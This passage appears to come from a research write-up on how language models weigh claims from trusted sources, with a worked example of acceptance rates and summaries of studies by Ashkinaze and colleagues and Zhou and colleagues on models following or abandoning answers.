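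Suppose a trusted source makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. A model accepts 98% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. A remedy lowers these rates to 70% and 20%. The model then rejects 60 more false claims but also 252 more true ones, so the remedy is worthwhile only if accepting a false claim does more than 4.2 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. If an attacker takes over the source and half its claims become false, the remedy makes the model reject 300 more false claims and 140 more true ones. Researchers should report the two acceptance rates separately, because a single accuracy figure depends on the share of claims that are false.

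Ashkinaze and colleagues' results show that models could improve at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, although the sites in the experiment ranged from reliable to unreliable. Models that started with the right answer kept it 78% of the time. Those that started with a wrong answer moved towards the truth 34% of the time and away from it 35% of the time. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating made models more sensitive to reliability, but they also abandoned more correct answers.

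Epistemic Context Learning does well when the trusted peer is right. But when Zhou and colleagues reversed the peers' reliability, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The drop confirms that the model was using the record, but also that it often followed a trusted peer to a wrong answer. To use the record without repeating a trusted peer's mistakes, a model would have to treat the record as a starting point and still check the new answer where it can.
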